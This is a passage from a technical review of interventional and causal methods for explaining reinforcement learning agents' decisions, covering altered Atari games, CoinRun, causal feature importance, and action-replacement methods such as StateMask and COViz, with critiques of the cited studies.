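Freezing the opponent still produces something unfamiliar. Each object looks normal, but in training the opponent was almost never at a very different height from the ball. No experiment can avoid this, because separating two cues that always agree means making them disagree. One might therefore say that the agents do follow the ball, and that the mismatch merely confuses them. For the made-up policy, this turns out to be the same claim in other words, since

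0.1 × ball + 0.9 × opponent = ball + 0.9 × (opponent − ball)

The right-hand side describes an agent that follows the ball but is pulled away from it whenever the opponent is somewhere else. No experiment can distinguish the two descriptions because they give the same action for every input.

An experiment could record the paddle's position while the opponent is frozen and compare it with the heights of the ball and the opponent. This could show whether the agent is pulled towards the opponent's height or moves erratically when the two heights differ. The scores in the table don't show this, because a miss counts the same wherever the paddle was. The SCoBots' decision tree is some evidence for the pull towards the opponent, but it belongs to a different kind of agent.

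The agent's input also affects how far its score falls. In the same test, PPO agents that saw frames with everything except the objects masked out fell from 18 to 12, while agents trained on ordinary frames fell much further, to −15. Simply making the ball easier to pick out may have reduced the agents' dependence on the opponent.

### Other games and human players

Blüml and colleagues tested the agents on 32 variations of 17 games, after training on 200 million frames of each original. They wanted changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so that a lower score would not just mean a harder game. To check this, they asked people to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The analysis covers 128 people. Four of the games show how different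 the results can be:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

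In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. The DQN agents stopped scoring altogether when the cars stood still, even though this makes the game trivial. In Space Invaders, the player can shelter behind shields. Moving these shields by three pixels reduced the DQN agents' score by almost 90 per cent, although the change neither adds nor hides any objects and people often don't notice it. Moving them by a single pixel reduced the score by about two thirds. The PPO agents lost much less, so this sensitivity to exact positions varies with how an agent is trained.

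The result in Kangaroo needs a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points than climbing. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight, so removing the monkeys removes their main source of reward. Their scores of about zero without the monkeys show that they never learned to reach the joey, which their training gave them little reason to do. The fault here is in the reward, whereas the Pong agents had a sensible reward but learned to earn it using an unreliable cue. Blüml and colleagues treat both as reliance on shortcuts. When Delfosse and colleagues gave SCoBots an extra reward for moving towards the joey, the agents completed the level.

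People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The change to Bank Heist adds police cars that constantly chase the player, so it isn't obviously a simplification. The change to Ms. Pac-Man alters the maze, and the researchers suspect that players' tiredness contributed to the lower scores. The study's main purpose was to test whether the changes make play harder for people, and in most games they do not seem to.

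The experiment is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that people adapt far better than agents. The human players all played the altered game last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They also had less than half an hour on the original game before the final test, while the agents had 200 million frames, or roughly 900 hours of play at the console's normal speed. People therefore had little time to develop specialised habits that the altered game could disrupt.

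Percentages can exaggerate the contrast too. In Pong, people gained three points, which counts as +55 per cent because they had started only slightly above random play, while IMPALA lost three points, which counts as −10 per cent because it had started much higher. In the altered game, IMPALA scored 6 and people scored −12.2, close to the DQN agents' −15. The confidence intervals for people's two Pong scores overlap, so people may not have improved.

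### Moving the coin in CoinRun

An agent that misses the ball in an altered game may be following the wrong cue, or it may have lost the ability to play. The platform game CoinRun gives a clearer case because the agent still acts competently. The player has to reach a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. Delfosse and colleagues report that di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and found that trained agents still headed for the end of the level.

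Nothing is missing from the altered frames, and the agents could still find their way through the level, so it is hard to attribute the result to unusual images. In training, their behaviour fitted the goal of reaching the coin as well as it fitted the goal of reaching the end of the level. Moving the coin showed which goal better described what they had learned.

Blüml and colleagues cite CoinRun to show that varied training does not prevent this kind of failure. CoinRun generates many different levels, but the coin was at the end of every training level, so adding more such levels would give the agent no further information about whether the intended goal was to get the coin or to reach the end. Including some levels with the coin elsewhere would provide that information, because an agent that ran past the coin would miss the reward.

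The test also leaves open whether the coin influenced the agents at all. Delfosse and colleagues write that the agents avoided the coin, but an agent that ignores coins can also run to the end without collecting it. Comparing the agent's routes with and without the coin in the level would distinguish avoiding from ignoring. If the routes are the same, the coin has no effect on the agent's route in that level.

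### Whether separately trained agents act alike

All these experiments test already trained agents. Training usually begins with random weights and involves random exploration, so a second run of the same algorithm may produce an agent that responds differently to the same change. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of how much such agents' responses differ.

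They train eleven agents with the same algorithm, changing only the random seed. One agent plays the game and supplies 30 states. The researchers then edit each state in dozens of ways, for example by removing an enemy or moving a shield, and record which actions the other ten agents choose. Interventional robustness, R, measures how far the ten agree:

R = 1 − JSD / log₂ N

N is the number of agents, so log₂ N is 3.32 with ten agents. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much several probability distributions differ. If each agent picks a single action, JSD equals the entropy of the group's choices, which is 0 bits when all agents agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two actions.

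| Choices of the ten agents | JSD | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All move left | 0 | 1 |
| Nine left, one right | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Five left, five right | 1 | 0.70 |
| Three left, three right, two stay, two shoot | 1.97 | 0.41 |

R would reach 0 only if all ten agents chose different actions. In a game with four actions, R cannot fall below 0.41, so a value of 0.70, which looks fairly high, can mean that the agents are evenly divided between two actions.

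The measure also penalises policies that choose actions at random. For these policies, the procedure draws one action from each agent, calculates R, and averages the result over 30 draws. Ten agents that each move left or right with equal probability would score about 0.72 on average, even though their policies are identical. This makes it harder to compare algorithms that produce random policies with those that always pick the action with the highest Q-value.

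Avery and colleagues applied the measure to eight algorithms in the Toybox versions of Space Invaders, Amidar and Breakout. The best agents generally agreed less in how they acted than the middling ones. Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, was an exception in Space Invaders, where its agents played well and agreed fairly closely. Two simpler algorithms, VQN and VSARSA, produced agents that agreed closely but played badly.

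Agreement can also be high because agents all repeat one default action, as DQN agents did early in training. Their agreement fell as they learned to play, then slowly recovered. Low agreement may also mean little in some states. When the ball in Breakout is still near the top of the screen, for instance, it hardly matters whether the paddle moves left or right, so two agents with the same strategy may choose differently. Avery and colleagues think it implausible that agents would share a strategy yet differ in individual actions, but they leave testing this to later work.

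Despite its name, R measures how much agents agree on an action, not whether an intervention changes what they do. Suppose ten agents all move left. If removing a shield makes them all move right, R is 1 both before and after. R is also 1 if they all keep moving left. To find the effect of the shield, one has to compare each agent's action before and after its removal. R then indicates whether the result is likely to hold for another agent trained in the same way.

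Differences between agents trained in the same way matter most to people who retrain their systems. Avery and colleagues give the example of an explanation that a stop sign makes a self-driving car stop. If agents from the same training procedure respond to the sign in different ways, the explanation may no longer be true after the car's next update. The same caution applies to the tests by Atrey and colleagues. They trained one agent for each game, and another agent trained with the same algorithm might have responded differently when they moved the tunnel or changed the score.

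## Modelling how state features cause one another

Experiments like freezing the opponent in Pong require a game that the experimenter can edit and replay. But someone who wants to know why an irrigation policy watered a field may have only records of past seasons. Wang and colleagues use such records to learn how an agent's state features affect one another. They then calculate how changing one feature would have affected the other features and the action. Their score therefore measures a feature's total effect on the action, while a saliency score measures its direct effect.

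### From a causal graph to an importance score

The user supplies a causal graph, whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Some arrows connect features at the same time step, such as humidity and crop weight, and others run from one time step to the next. Wang and colleagues also draw an arrow from every feature in the state to the action. The calculation has four steps:

1. Learn an equation for each variable from recorded trajectories, in the form V = f(direct causes of V) + U, where U is noise. The researchers use linear regression or small neural networks.
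2. Recover the noise at the moment in question by subtracting the prediction of f from each variable's actual value.
3. Shift one feature by a small amount δ, keep the noise the same, and recalculate every variable that depends on that feature.
4. Divide the size of the change in the action by δ.

As a formula, with a for the actual action:

importance of feature i = | (action if feature i were sᵢ + δ and the others responded) − a | / δ

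In their experiments, they average the results for a shift up and a shift down.

Wang and colleagues compare this with saliency on a policy that uses three features, where s₁ also affects s₂:

A = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂² + c₃s₃

s₂ = c₁₂s₁ + u₂

Suppose c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.5 and c₁₂ = 2, and we observe s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1. The noise u₂ must then be 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. The table shows what happens if s₁ rises by 0.1 and s₃ stays the same.

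| Treatment of s₂ | s₂ before and after | Change in action | Importance of s₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold it fixed | 1 → 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Let it respond, with the recovered noise of −1 | 1 → 1.2 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Let it respond, with an average noise of 0 | 2 → 2.2 | 0.52 | 5.2 |

Saliency gives s₁ a score of 1, and the causal method gives it 3.2. The last row shows how much the result changes if we skip the recovery step. Lowering s₁ by 0.1 gives a score of 2.8, so the average over both directions is 3. The chain rule gives the same number, because the derivative of the action with respect to s₁ is 1 directly plus 2 through s₂.

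The formula discards the effect's sign, which can hide the difference between direct and total effects. For the watering agent with the policy A = 2C − H, the direct effect of humidity is −1 and the total effect is +1, so both methods give humidity a score of 1. If the policy were A = C − H, the two paths would cancel, and the causal score would be zero even though the network uses the humidity reading.

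### Irrigation, braking and Blackjack

In the full irrigation simulation, the policy chooses the amount of water from humidity, crop weight and solar radiation:

water = (radiation² − 0.4 × humidity) × (1.6 × crop weight + 0.2) / 0.6

In the state that Wang and colleagues analyse, humidity is 0.12, crop weight is 0.44 and radiation is 0.70, so the agent pours 0.67. Their method also scores rain, which has no saliency score because the policy doesn't receive it as an input. In the simulator, an extra 0.1 of rain raises humidity by 0.07, so rain should score about 0.7 times as high as humidity.

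Humidity scored higher with the paper's method than with saliency, which the paper attributes to humidity's effect on the crop. But in the simulator's equations, humidity has very little influence on watering through the crop. With crop weight fixed, the agent gives 0.60 less water per unit of humidity. Including the crop's response changes this figure by at most 0.03, or 5 per cent, for any irrigation level between 0 and 1 in the growth equation. This usually makes the total effect smaller, because extra humidity helps the crop grow and the agent gives heavier crops more water. If humidity's score was much higher than its saliency, the likely cause is an error in the learned equations.

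The braking car accelerates fully while its distance from the end, D, is greater than v²/(2e), and then brakes fully. Here v is the car's top speed and e is its maximum braking. The car's distance from the start, X, has no direct effect on its action, so the peak importance of 0.502 for X comes entirely from the arrow from X to D in the causal graph.

The height of this peak depends on δ. Suppose the top speed is 20 metres per second and the maximum acceleration and braking are both 4 metres per second squared, so the car brakes at 50 metres. At 55 metres, with δ set to 10 metres, moving the car forward changes the action from +4 to −4, or 0.8 per metre. Moving it back doesn't change the action, so the score, which is the average of the two, is 0.4. With δ set to 20 metres, the score would be 0.2, but it would be above zero along twice as much of the road. Wang and colleagues found both effects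 when they varied δ, and warn against comparing scores calculated with different values of it.

The car's velocity at the previous step scored zero throughout, although it helps determine the car's current position. One time step is probably too short for a small change in velocity to move the car past the point where it starts to brake. A feature can therefore score zero even if it has a causal path to the action.

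We can't determine the direction of the arrow between X and D from recorded trajectories. The two distances always add up to the length of the road, so an equation that predicts X from D fits as well as one that predicts D from X. If the arrow ran from D to X, the importance of X would be zero. The physical reason for drawing it from X to D is that moving the car changes both distances, while moving the end of the road changes only D. This assumes that X is the car's actual position. If X is only an odometer reading, a fault in the odometer changes neither D nor the action.

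Wang and colleagues' second score, which they used in Blackjack, measures the change in the Q-value:

Q-based importance = | Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) | / δ

Here s′ is the state after the shift and all its effects, and a′ is the action the policy would choose in s′. They recommend this score only as a supplement, and give an example of how it can mislead. In the example, the reward is 100 × S₂ + a × S₁, and the agent chooses a = 1 or a = −1 to match the sign of S₁. If S₁ is 0.5, a shift of 0.1 gives S₂ a score of 100 and S₁ a score of 1, although only S₁ determines the action.

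They also used Blackjack to trace influence over several steps. They joined copies of the graph, one for each time step, so that an early change could affect a later action. The recovered noise includes the luck of the draw, so the player gets the same cards again. Suppose a hand goes from 12 to 15 to 17 as the player draws a 3 and a 2. Adding one point to the hand at any of these steps makes the final hand 18, as long as the player still draws both cards. This is why the hand had about the same importance at every earlier step in the experiment. Earlier actions had more importance the closer they were to the final one.

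Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state features. The scores were similar to those from saliency except for the lander's position and angle, which also affect whether its legs touch the ground. They judged the scores in all their experiments by whether they made sense, and left benchmarks and user studies to later work. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a causal model correctly ranked the pole's angle as the most important feature for balancing a pole on a cart. The only baseline gave every feature the same importance, so the test does not show that the model is better than saliency.

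### Whether saliency is only associational

Conditioning on a policy's complete input gives the same result as setting it, so saliency measures a causal effect, although Wang and colleagues call it associational. In the three-feature example, the score of 1 is the direct effect and the score of 3.2 is the total effect.

They also argue that associational methods can't recover the noise and so can't answer counterfactual questions about a particular case. This limitation matters for total effects, as the difference between 3.2 and 5.2 shows, but not for direct effects, because we already know the policy's other inputs.

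*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also describes the effect of changing a model's input as "inherently association". In its example, a model predicts more drownings when someone raises the figure for ice-cream sales, but ice cream does not cause drownings. This is a good objection to treating a predictive model's sensitivities as facts about the world. It doesn't apply in the same way to an agent's policy, because the policy produces the action instead of predicting something that happens elsewhere. If a policy irrigated according to ice-cream sales, changing the sales figure in its input would change the irrigation itself.

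Their own theorem supports this by giving conditions under which a feature has a nonzero average effect on a model's output exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome. The main conditions are that the model matches the outcome's true probabilities, that the data include every direct cause, and that no feature is an effect of the outcome. A policy meets these three conditions because it matches its own action probabilities by definition, its complete input contains every feature that directly affects the action, and the action comes after those features. The theorem also requires that the data contain no accidental cancellations, which could hide a real effect.

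One can test whether a feature caused a program's output by changing the input and running the program again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is therefore too broad in warning that standard attribution methods can't support claims such as "this feature caused the prediction" without strong assumptions about how the data arose. The warning is right for claims about the world, which need a separate causal model.

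### Choosing between direct and total effects

The choice between the direct and total effect depends on what will change. To find out whether the car can do without its odometer, an engineer needs the direct effect of X, which is zero. An engineer who relied on the peak of 0.502 would wrongly conclude that the policy needs the odometer. To find out what the car would do further along the road, the engineer needs the total effect, because D would change too.

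Advice to people also needs to account for total effects. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) gives the example of a recommendation, based on a crop yield model, to farm at a higher elevation. Increasing only the elevation in the model's input would raise the predicted yield. But elevation affects other growing conditions, so following the advice might leave the predicted yield unchanged.

Researchers who use Shapley values disagree about the same choice. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) drops the distinction that Janzing and colleagues make between features in the world and a program's inputs, so a feature also gets credit for its effects through other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. A related question is how to fill in missing features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues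 that the answer depends on whether the explanation should describe the model or the data.

Gradients can measure total effects too. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, add a causal graph to integrated gradients. They split the change in each feature along the path into a part that its causes predict and a remainder, and give the causes credit for the predicted part. The three-feature example shows the difference if we leave out s₃ and start from a baseline where s₁ and s₂ are both 0:

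| Method | Credit for s₁ | Credit for s₂ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| With an arrow from s₁ to s₂ | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

With the arrow, s₂ gets a negative score because its actual value, 1, is lower than the 2 predicted from s₁ = 1. Michiels and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and gene expression, not on reinforcement learning policies. On the synthetic data, it was as accurate as causal Shapley values and took far less computation.

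### Explaining an action by its consequences

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a causal model to explain what an action is for. This action influence model is a graph in which arrows show how one state feature affects another, and each arrow is labelled with an action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, the action "build a supply depot" labels an arrow from the number of workers to the number of depots. The researchers draw the graph by hand and use regression to learn the equations relating the features from the agent's experience during training.

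The method answers "why did you do that?" by following the arrows from the action to the rewards it can lead to, and it reports only the first and last links in the chain. It answers "why not something else?" by comparing the chains for the two actions. In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The answer is that more depots serve the eventual goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The method gets this answer by comparing the actual number of depots (1) with the number at which the model would select barracks (3).

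This calculation never runs the policy, so it doesn't check whether the agent would build barracks if it had three depots. An agent that built depots out of habit would get the same explanation. The explanation is therefore evidence about what depots do in the game, but only a guess about why the agent builds them.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the models could predict the agent's next action. They compared each equation's prediction with the current value of its variable and chose the action with the largest difference. With the best regression method for each environment, this choice was correct 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II and between 56.9 and 86.0 per cent of the time in five simpler environments. The paper doesn't compare these figures with the accuracy of always guessing the most common action, so it is hard to know how good they are.

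In a study, 120 participants watched clips of the StarCraft II agent and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. They scored 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know", so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| More detailed action influence model | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
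| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not do significantly better than either. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. The study shows that explaining an action's consequences can help people predict what an agent will do, even if the explanation does not describe how the network chose the action.

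### Learning the graph from data

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* identifies the hand-drawn graph as the shortcoming of action influence models. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the graph instead. They draw an arrow from one variable to another if the first variable's current value helps to predict the second's next value when all the other current values are known. In a test environment with a known graph, they recovered the causal links with 99.3 per cent accuracy.

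A learned graph can still miss links that the agent seldom explored. In a StarCraft II task, Yu and colleagues found no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers collect more minerals. They suggest the agent hadn't tried building enough workers. In Lunar Lander, they found no causes for whether the lander comes to rest, and concluded that coming to rest was not important to the policy. That doesn't follow, because the recorded landings may have given too little evidence. Their graphs also contain no arrows between features at the same time step, so they would not include the link from humidity to crop weight that Wang and colleagues need.

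In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object to attaching arrows to actions in games where many units act at once. They study a small strategy game, MicroRTS, and estimate how the number of one kind of unit affects the change in the number of another. They draw an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimated effects have the same sign. In a study with eight experienced players, participants correctly predicted what would happen next in eight of eight cases with these graphs, and in four of eight with Shapley-based scores and access to earlier states. The study is too small to show much beyond the graphs being usable. Experts still had to choose the features. Zhang and colleagues present the graphs as models of the agent's behaviour, not of its network's computations.

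### When the causal model is wrong

If the graph is missing a feature, a supposedly causal score may measure only an association. In the watering example, the hidden feature is soil quality. The records contain two kinds of field, one with humidity 3 and crop weight 4, and the other with humidity 4 and crop weight 7. A regression would fit these records exactly with crop weight = 3 × humidity − 5. But one unit of humidity actually adds only one unit of crop weight, and the difference in soil accounts for the other two.

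With the learned equation, raising humidity from 3 to 4 raises crop weight to 7 and the water from 5 to 10. The importance of humidity is therefore 5, although its true total effect is 1. We would get the same 5 by comparing dry and damp fields in the records, which is conditioning. Saliency would avoid this error because it doesn't use the learned equation. Wang and colleagues avoid it by assuming that each noise term affects only one variable, which rules out a shared hidden cause like soil.

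Even with the right graph, errors in the equations affect the scores, and recovering the noise makes these errors harder to notice. Suppose the regression in the three-feature example learns c₁₂ = 1.5 instead of 2. The recovered noise is then −0.5 instead of −1, and the model still reproduces s₂ = 1 exactly. But shifting s₁ by 0.1 now raises s₂ to 1.15 instead of 1.2, and the importance of s₁ falls from 3.2 to 2.6. Testing the equations on new trajectories would reveal this error, but not the one in the watering example, where the wrong equation predicts every field perfectly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect model biases the scores, and suggest reporting how uncertain each score is.

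Images are harder still because the method needs variables that can sensibly cause one another. In Pong, these would be the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, not thousands of pixels. One program would have to extract the heights from each frame, and another would have to draw the altered frame, because a policy trained on pixels can't take heights as input. An editable version of the game can draw the frame and simulate the opponent's response without a learned model. A learned causal model is therefore most useful when the state is a short list of meaningful measurements and nobody can rerun the environment, as with a greenhouse or a field.

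## Changing the agent's actions

An experimenter can leave the observation unchanged and replace the action the network chooses with a different one. Suppose a Pong agent chooses to move up and the experimenter moves its paddle down instead. If the agent then misses a ball it would otherwise have hit, the switch caused the miss. But the experiment doesn't show why the network chose to move up, because the network had already finished its calculation for that frame.

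Changing an action shows how it affected later events and the return. The agent still follows its policy at every later step and may correct for the change, so the measured effect is a total effect that includes any such corrections.

### When the choice hardly matters

An input can have a large effect on an action that has almost no effect on the return. Suppose a Pong agent moves up if the ball is above the centre of its paddle and down if it is below. The paddle moves 4 pixels per step and extends 8 pixels above and below its centre. The ball is moving horizontally, 10 pixels above the centre.

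| Steps until the ball arrives | Move the ball 20 pixels lower | Move the paddle down instead of up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Agent chooses down | No effect on the return, because 19 steps remain to close a gap of 14 pixels |
| 1 | Agent chooses down | The paddle is 14 pixels away, and the agent loses a point |

The ball's height has the same effect on the choice in both rows, but the choice affects the return only in the second. An action can also affect the return when no input influences the action. For example, if a car accelerates regardless of what it observes, forcing it to brake might still prevent a crash.

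### Replacing actions with random ones

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment as the return an agent can expect to lose if random actions replace its own for the next n steps:

criticality = E[return with the agent's own actions] − E[return with n random actions first]

To estimate it, they save the simulator's state and let the agent continue normally. They then return to the saved state many times and begin each run with n random actions. If the environment has chance events, they must also repeat the normal run. They count rewards only up to a horizon, because discounting shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of 459 steps keeps the expected error below 1 per cent, assuming that the changes in reward have the same distribution at every step.

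Exact Q-values would give the effect of a single random action without extra runs. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 2, and the agent takes the first. A random action has an average Q-value of 7, so the criticality is 3. Forcing the second action would lower the expected return by 1 and forcing the third would lower it by 8, so the result depends heavily on the replacement. But an agent's Q-values are estimates, and Grushin and colleagues treat quick measures of this kind as proxies whose relation to true criticality they have to establish from data.

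They use that relation to calculate a safety margin, which is the number of random actions an agent can take with high confidence that its expected loss will stay within a chosen limit. For an agent playing the Atari shooting game Beamrider, 47 per cent of its losses fell within the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins. They suggest that supervising only those 5 per cent of decisions could prevent about half of the agent's errors. This is optimistic. The margin shows where wrong actions would do the most harm, but a supervisor would also need to know a better action, and the mistake that led to the loss may have come earlier. Low criticality also doesn't always mean that an agent is safe. If a ship can no longer avoid a collision, its criticality is low because random steering wouldn't make the outcome worse.

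### Training a network to find the decisive moments

Estimating criticality separately at every step of a long game takes many simulations. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, instead train a second network, the mask network, to decide when random actions would do no harm. At each step it receives the current state and either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a different one chosen at random. Training solves the problem

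minimise | expected return with the mask − expected return without it |, while randomising at least a share c of the actions

Without the second requirement, the mask network could succeed by never replacing anything. After training, a high probability of replacement marks a step as unimportant. The method treats the agent as part of the environment and needs only its actions, not its gradients or value estimates. In Pong, it rated the steps when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle as most important and those when the ball was flying towards the opponent as least important.

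Across ten games, the masked agents' average return differed from the original agents' by 5.17 per cent on average and by 14.98 per cent at most. To test fidelity, the researchers picked the stretch of each game with the most high-ranking steps, made the agent act randomly there, and let it finish the game normally. This changed the final reward more when StateMask selected the stretches than when any of three other methods did. Two of these methods rank steps by the agent's value estimates, and the third, EDGE, learns to predict the return from recorded episodes.

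StateMask has an advantage here because its training already uses random actions and their effect on the return. A second test is somewhat more independent of that training. The researchers attacked agents at 10 per cent of their steps. When StateMask selected the steps, the Pong agent's winning rate fell by 84.9 points, compared with 63.0 for the best alternative. In Connect 4 the falls were 35.4 and 33.3, a difference smaller than StateMask's standard deviation of 3.0.

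The researchers also retrained agents from the start of the critical stretches. This raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games they list, slightly more than the other methods did. *RICE* (2024) develops the idea by having the agent explore from a mix of critical states and the usual starting states during further training.

In a survey, 41 people watched videos with the critical steps highlighted and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. Of them, 71 per cent chose StateMask for a nearly optimal agent and 59 per cent chose it for a weaker one. The survey didn't test whether the highlights helped anyone predict or correct the agent.

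Because the mask network randomises many steps in the same episode, its scores can miss effects that cancel out. Suppose randomising one step lowers the return by 3, and randomising another raises it by 3 because the agent usually makes a mistake there. Randomising both leaves the return unchanged, so the network may mark two important steps as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Redundant actions cause a different problem. If braking at either of two steps is enough to avoid a crash, the network may learn to randomise either one, but not both. The step it leaves unchanged then looks decisive, although changing that step alone in the original policy would have no effect.

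*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends the method to several agents, which share the states where they have tried random actions so that they don't all explore the same ones. Randomising the critical steps lowered the reward in Pong by 15.1 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for StateMask. Maliha and Hougen describe this as the smallest fall, but their table shows that it is the largest, which is the better result by the paper's criterion.

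These figures are weak evidence that the new method finds critical moments more accurately. It trains the agents and their masks together, so a larger fall may mean that its agents depend more on those actions. Some of the numbers are also odd. The average reward in Pong is 22.5, above the standard game's maximum of 21, so the game or its scoring must differ. Each of the four comparison methods also has the same KL score in all four main environments, to two decimal places.

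### Showing people the result of another action

COViz, the method in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), shows what would have happened after a different action, which a criticality score doesn't. In a driving simulator, it forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it drive normally afterwards, and records the next seven states. People watch a video of the car's actual route with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been.

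For each agent, the researchers selected four moments at which the two routes ended in states with very different value estimates. They had first tried moments where the Q-values of the available actions differed most, but at those moments the agent usually returned to its original path after a single forced action, so the two routes looked almost the same. They suggest that future work force a sequence of actions.

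Three agents were trained with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which rewards each agent valued more. The studies compared COViz with reward decomposition, a bar chart that divides an action's Q-value among the types of reward. In the first study each participant saw one kind of explanation, and in the second each saw all three.

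| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 64% | 63% |

The combination of COViz and reward decomposition did significantly better than every alternative in both studies, while the two methods alone did not differ significantly from each other. The paper reports that each method alone did better than chance. But its sample question offers two answers. If all the questions did, chance would be 50%, and only the combination would have done better than that.

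People's preferences didn't match their performance. In the second study, 57 per cent ranked COViz first and 53 per cent ranked the combination last. Some found it confusing to follow a video and a chart at once.

It makes sense that combining the video with the chart helps, because the video shows what each action leads to and the chart shows the agent's predicted rewards. Like action influence models, the video alone can't establish a motive, because a car that moves right out of habit could produce the same pair of routes as one that moves right to collect a reward.

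### Summarising many small shifts as one cause

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make much smaller changes to many actions in the same episode. They add a random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to each action the policy chooses:

executed action = chosen action + random shift

They set the size of the shifts at the point where stronger ones would begin to harm performance significantly. This leaves the agent's usual behaviour largely intact. They then fit a model with only two variables, the return Y and a summary cause Z. It contains two learned maps:

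- τ calculates Z from the states and actions of an episode.
- ω converts a whole set of shifts into a single change in Z.

In the model, Y is a multiple of Z plus noise, and the shifts can affect Y only through Z.

The maps should satisfy interventional consistency, which means that two ways of calculating the effect of a set of shifts should give the same distribution of Z and Y. The first applies the shifts to the real agent, runs it, and calculates Z from what happened. The second uses ω to change Z in the small model.

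A made-up episode with two actions shows how this works. The second action partly compensates for the first, i₁ and i₂ are the shifts, and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero:

A₁ = i₁ + noise

A₂ = −A₁ + i₂ + noise

Y = 3A₁ + A₂ + noise

Here τ is Z = 3A₁ + A₂, and ω is 2i₁ + i₂. The table gives averages.

| Shift | A₁ | A₂ | Z from τ | Change in Z from ω | Y |
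| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First action, by 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second action, by 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first action has a weight of 3 in τ but 2 in ω. Raising the first action by 1 adds 3 to the return if the second action stays fixed, but only 2 if the policy adjusts the second action in response.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, both maps can be nonlinear, so a high value of a variable can matter differently from a low one. Each map adds up a separate contribution from every variable at every time step, so people can read it as a heat map of values against time. But such a sum cannot express interactions between variables, such as an angle that matters only at a certain speed.

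### When there is only one possible summary

If several pairs of maps were equally consistent, the explanation would depend on which pair the training happened to find. Kekić and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, apart from rescaling Z or adding a constant to it, under these conditions:

- Noise and shifts simply add to the equations for the states and actions, and this noise is independent of the noise in the rewards.
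- The noise satisfies a technical condition, which the normal distribution meets, ensuring that a difference between two candidates for τ cannot average out to zero under every shift.
- Z has some effect on the return.
- An exactly consistent solution exists for every possible shift of every state and action.

The last condition is hard to meet. The researchers prove that exact solutions exist for one class of systems, but not for systems in general, and in the reinforcement learning experiments they shift actions but never states. The made-up episode shows why the choice of shifts matters. If we shift only the first action, the map Z = 2A₁ is also exactly consistent, because substituting the equation for A₂ gives Y = 2A₁ + noise. One solution then gives the second action a weight of 1 and the other gives it a weight of 0. We can rule out the wrong one only by shifting the second action.

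The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the heat maps for real policies are the only possible ones. Kekić and colleagues also suspect that infinitely many solutions can fit equally well when the shifts cover only part of the possible range. They add a term to the training loss that favours a normally distributed Z, which discourages contrived solutions. The method found the right maps in ten artificial systems with known answers, where they could shift every cause.

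### A lopsided pendulum policy and a table-tennis robot

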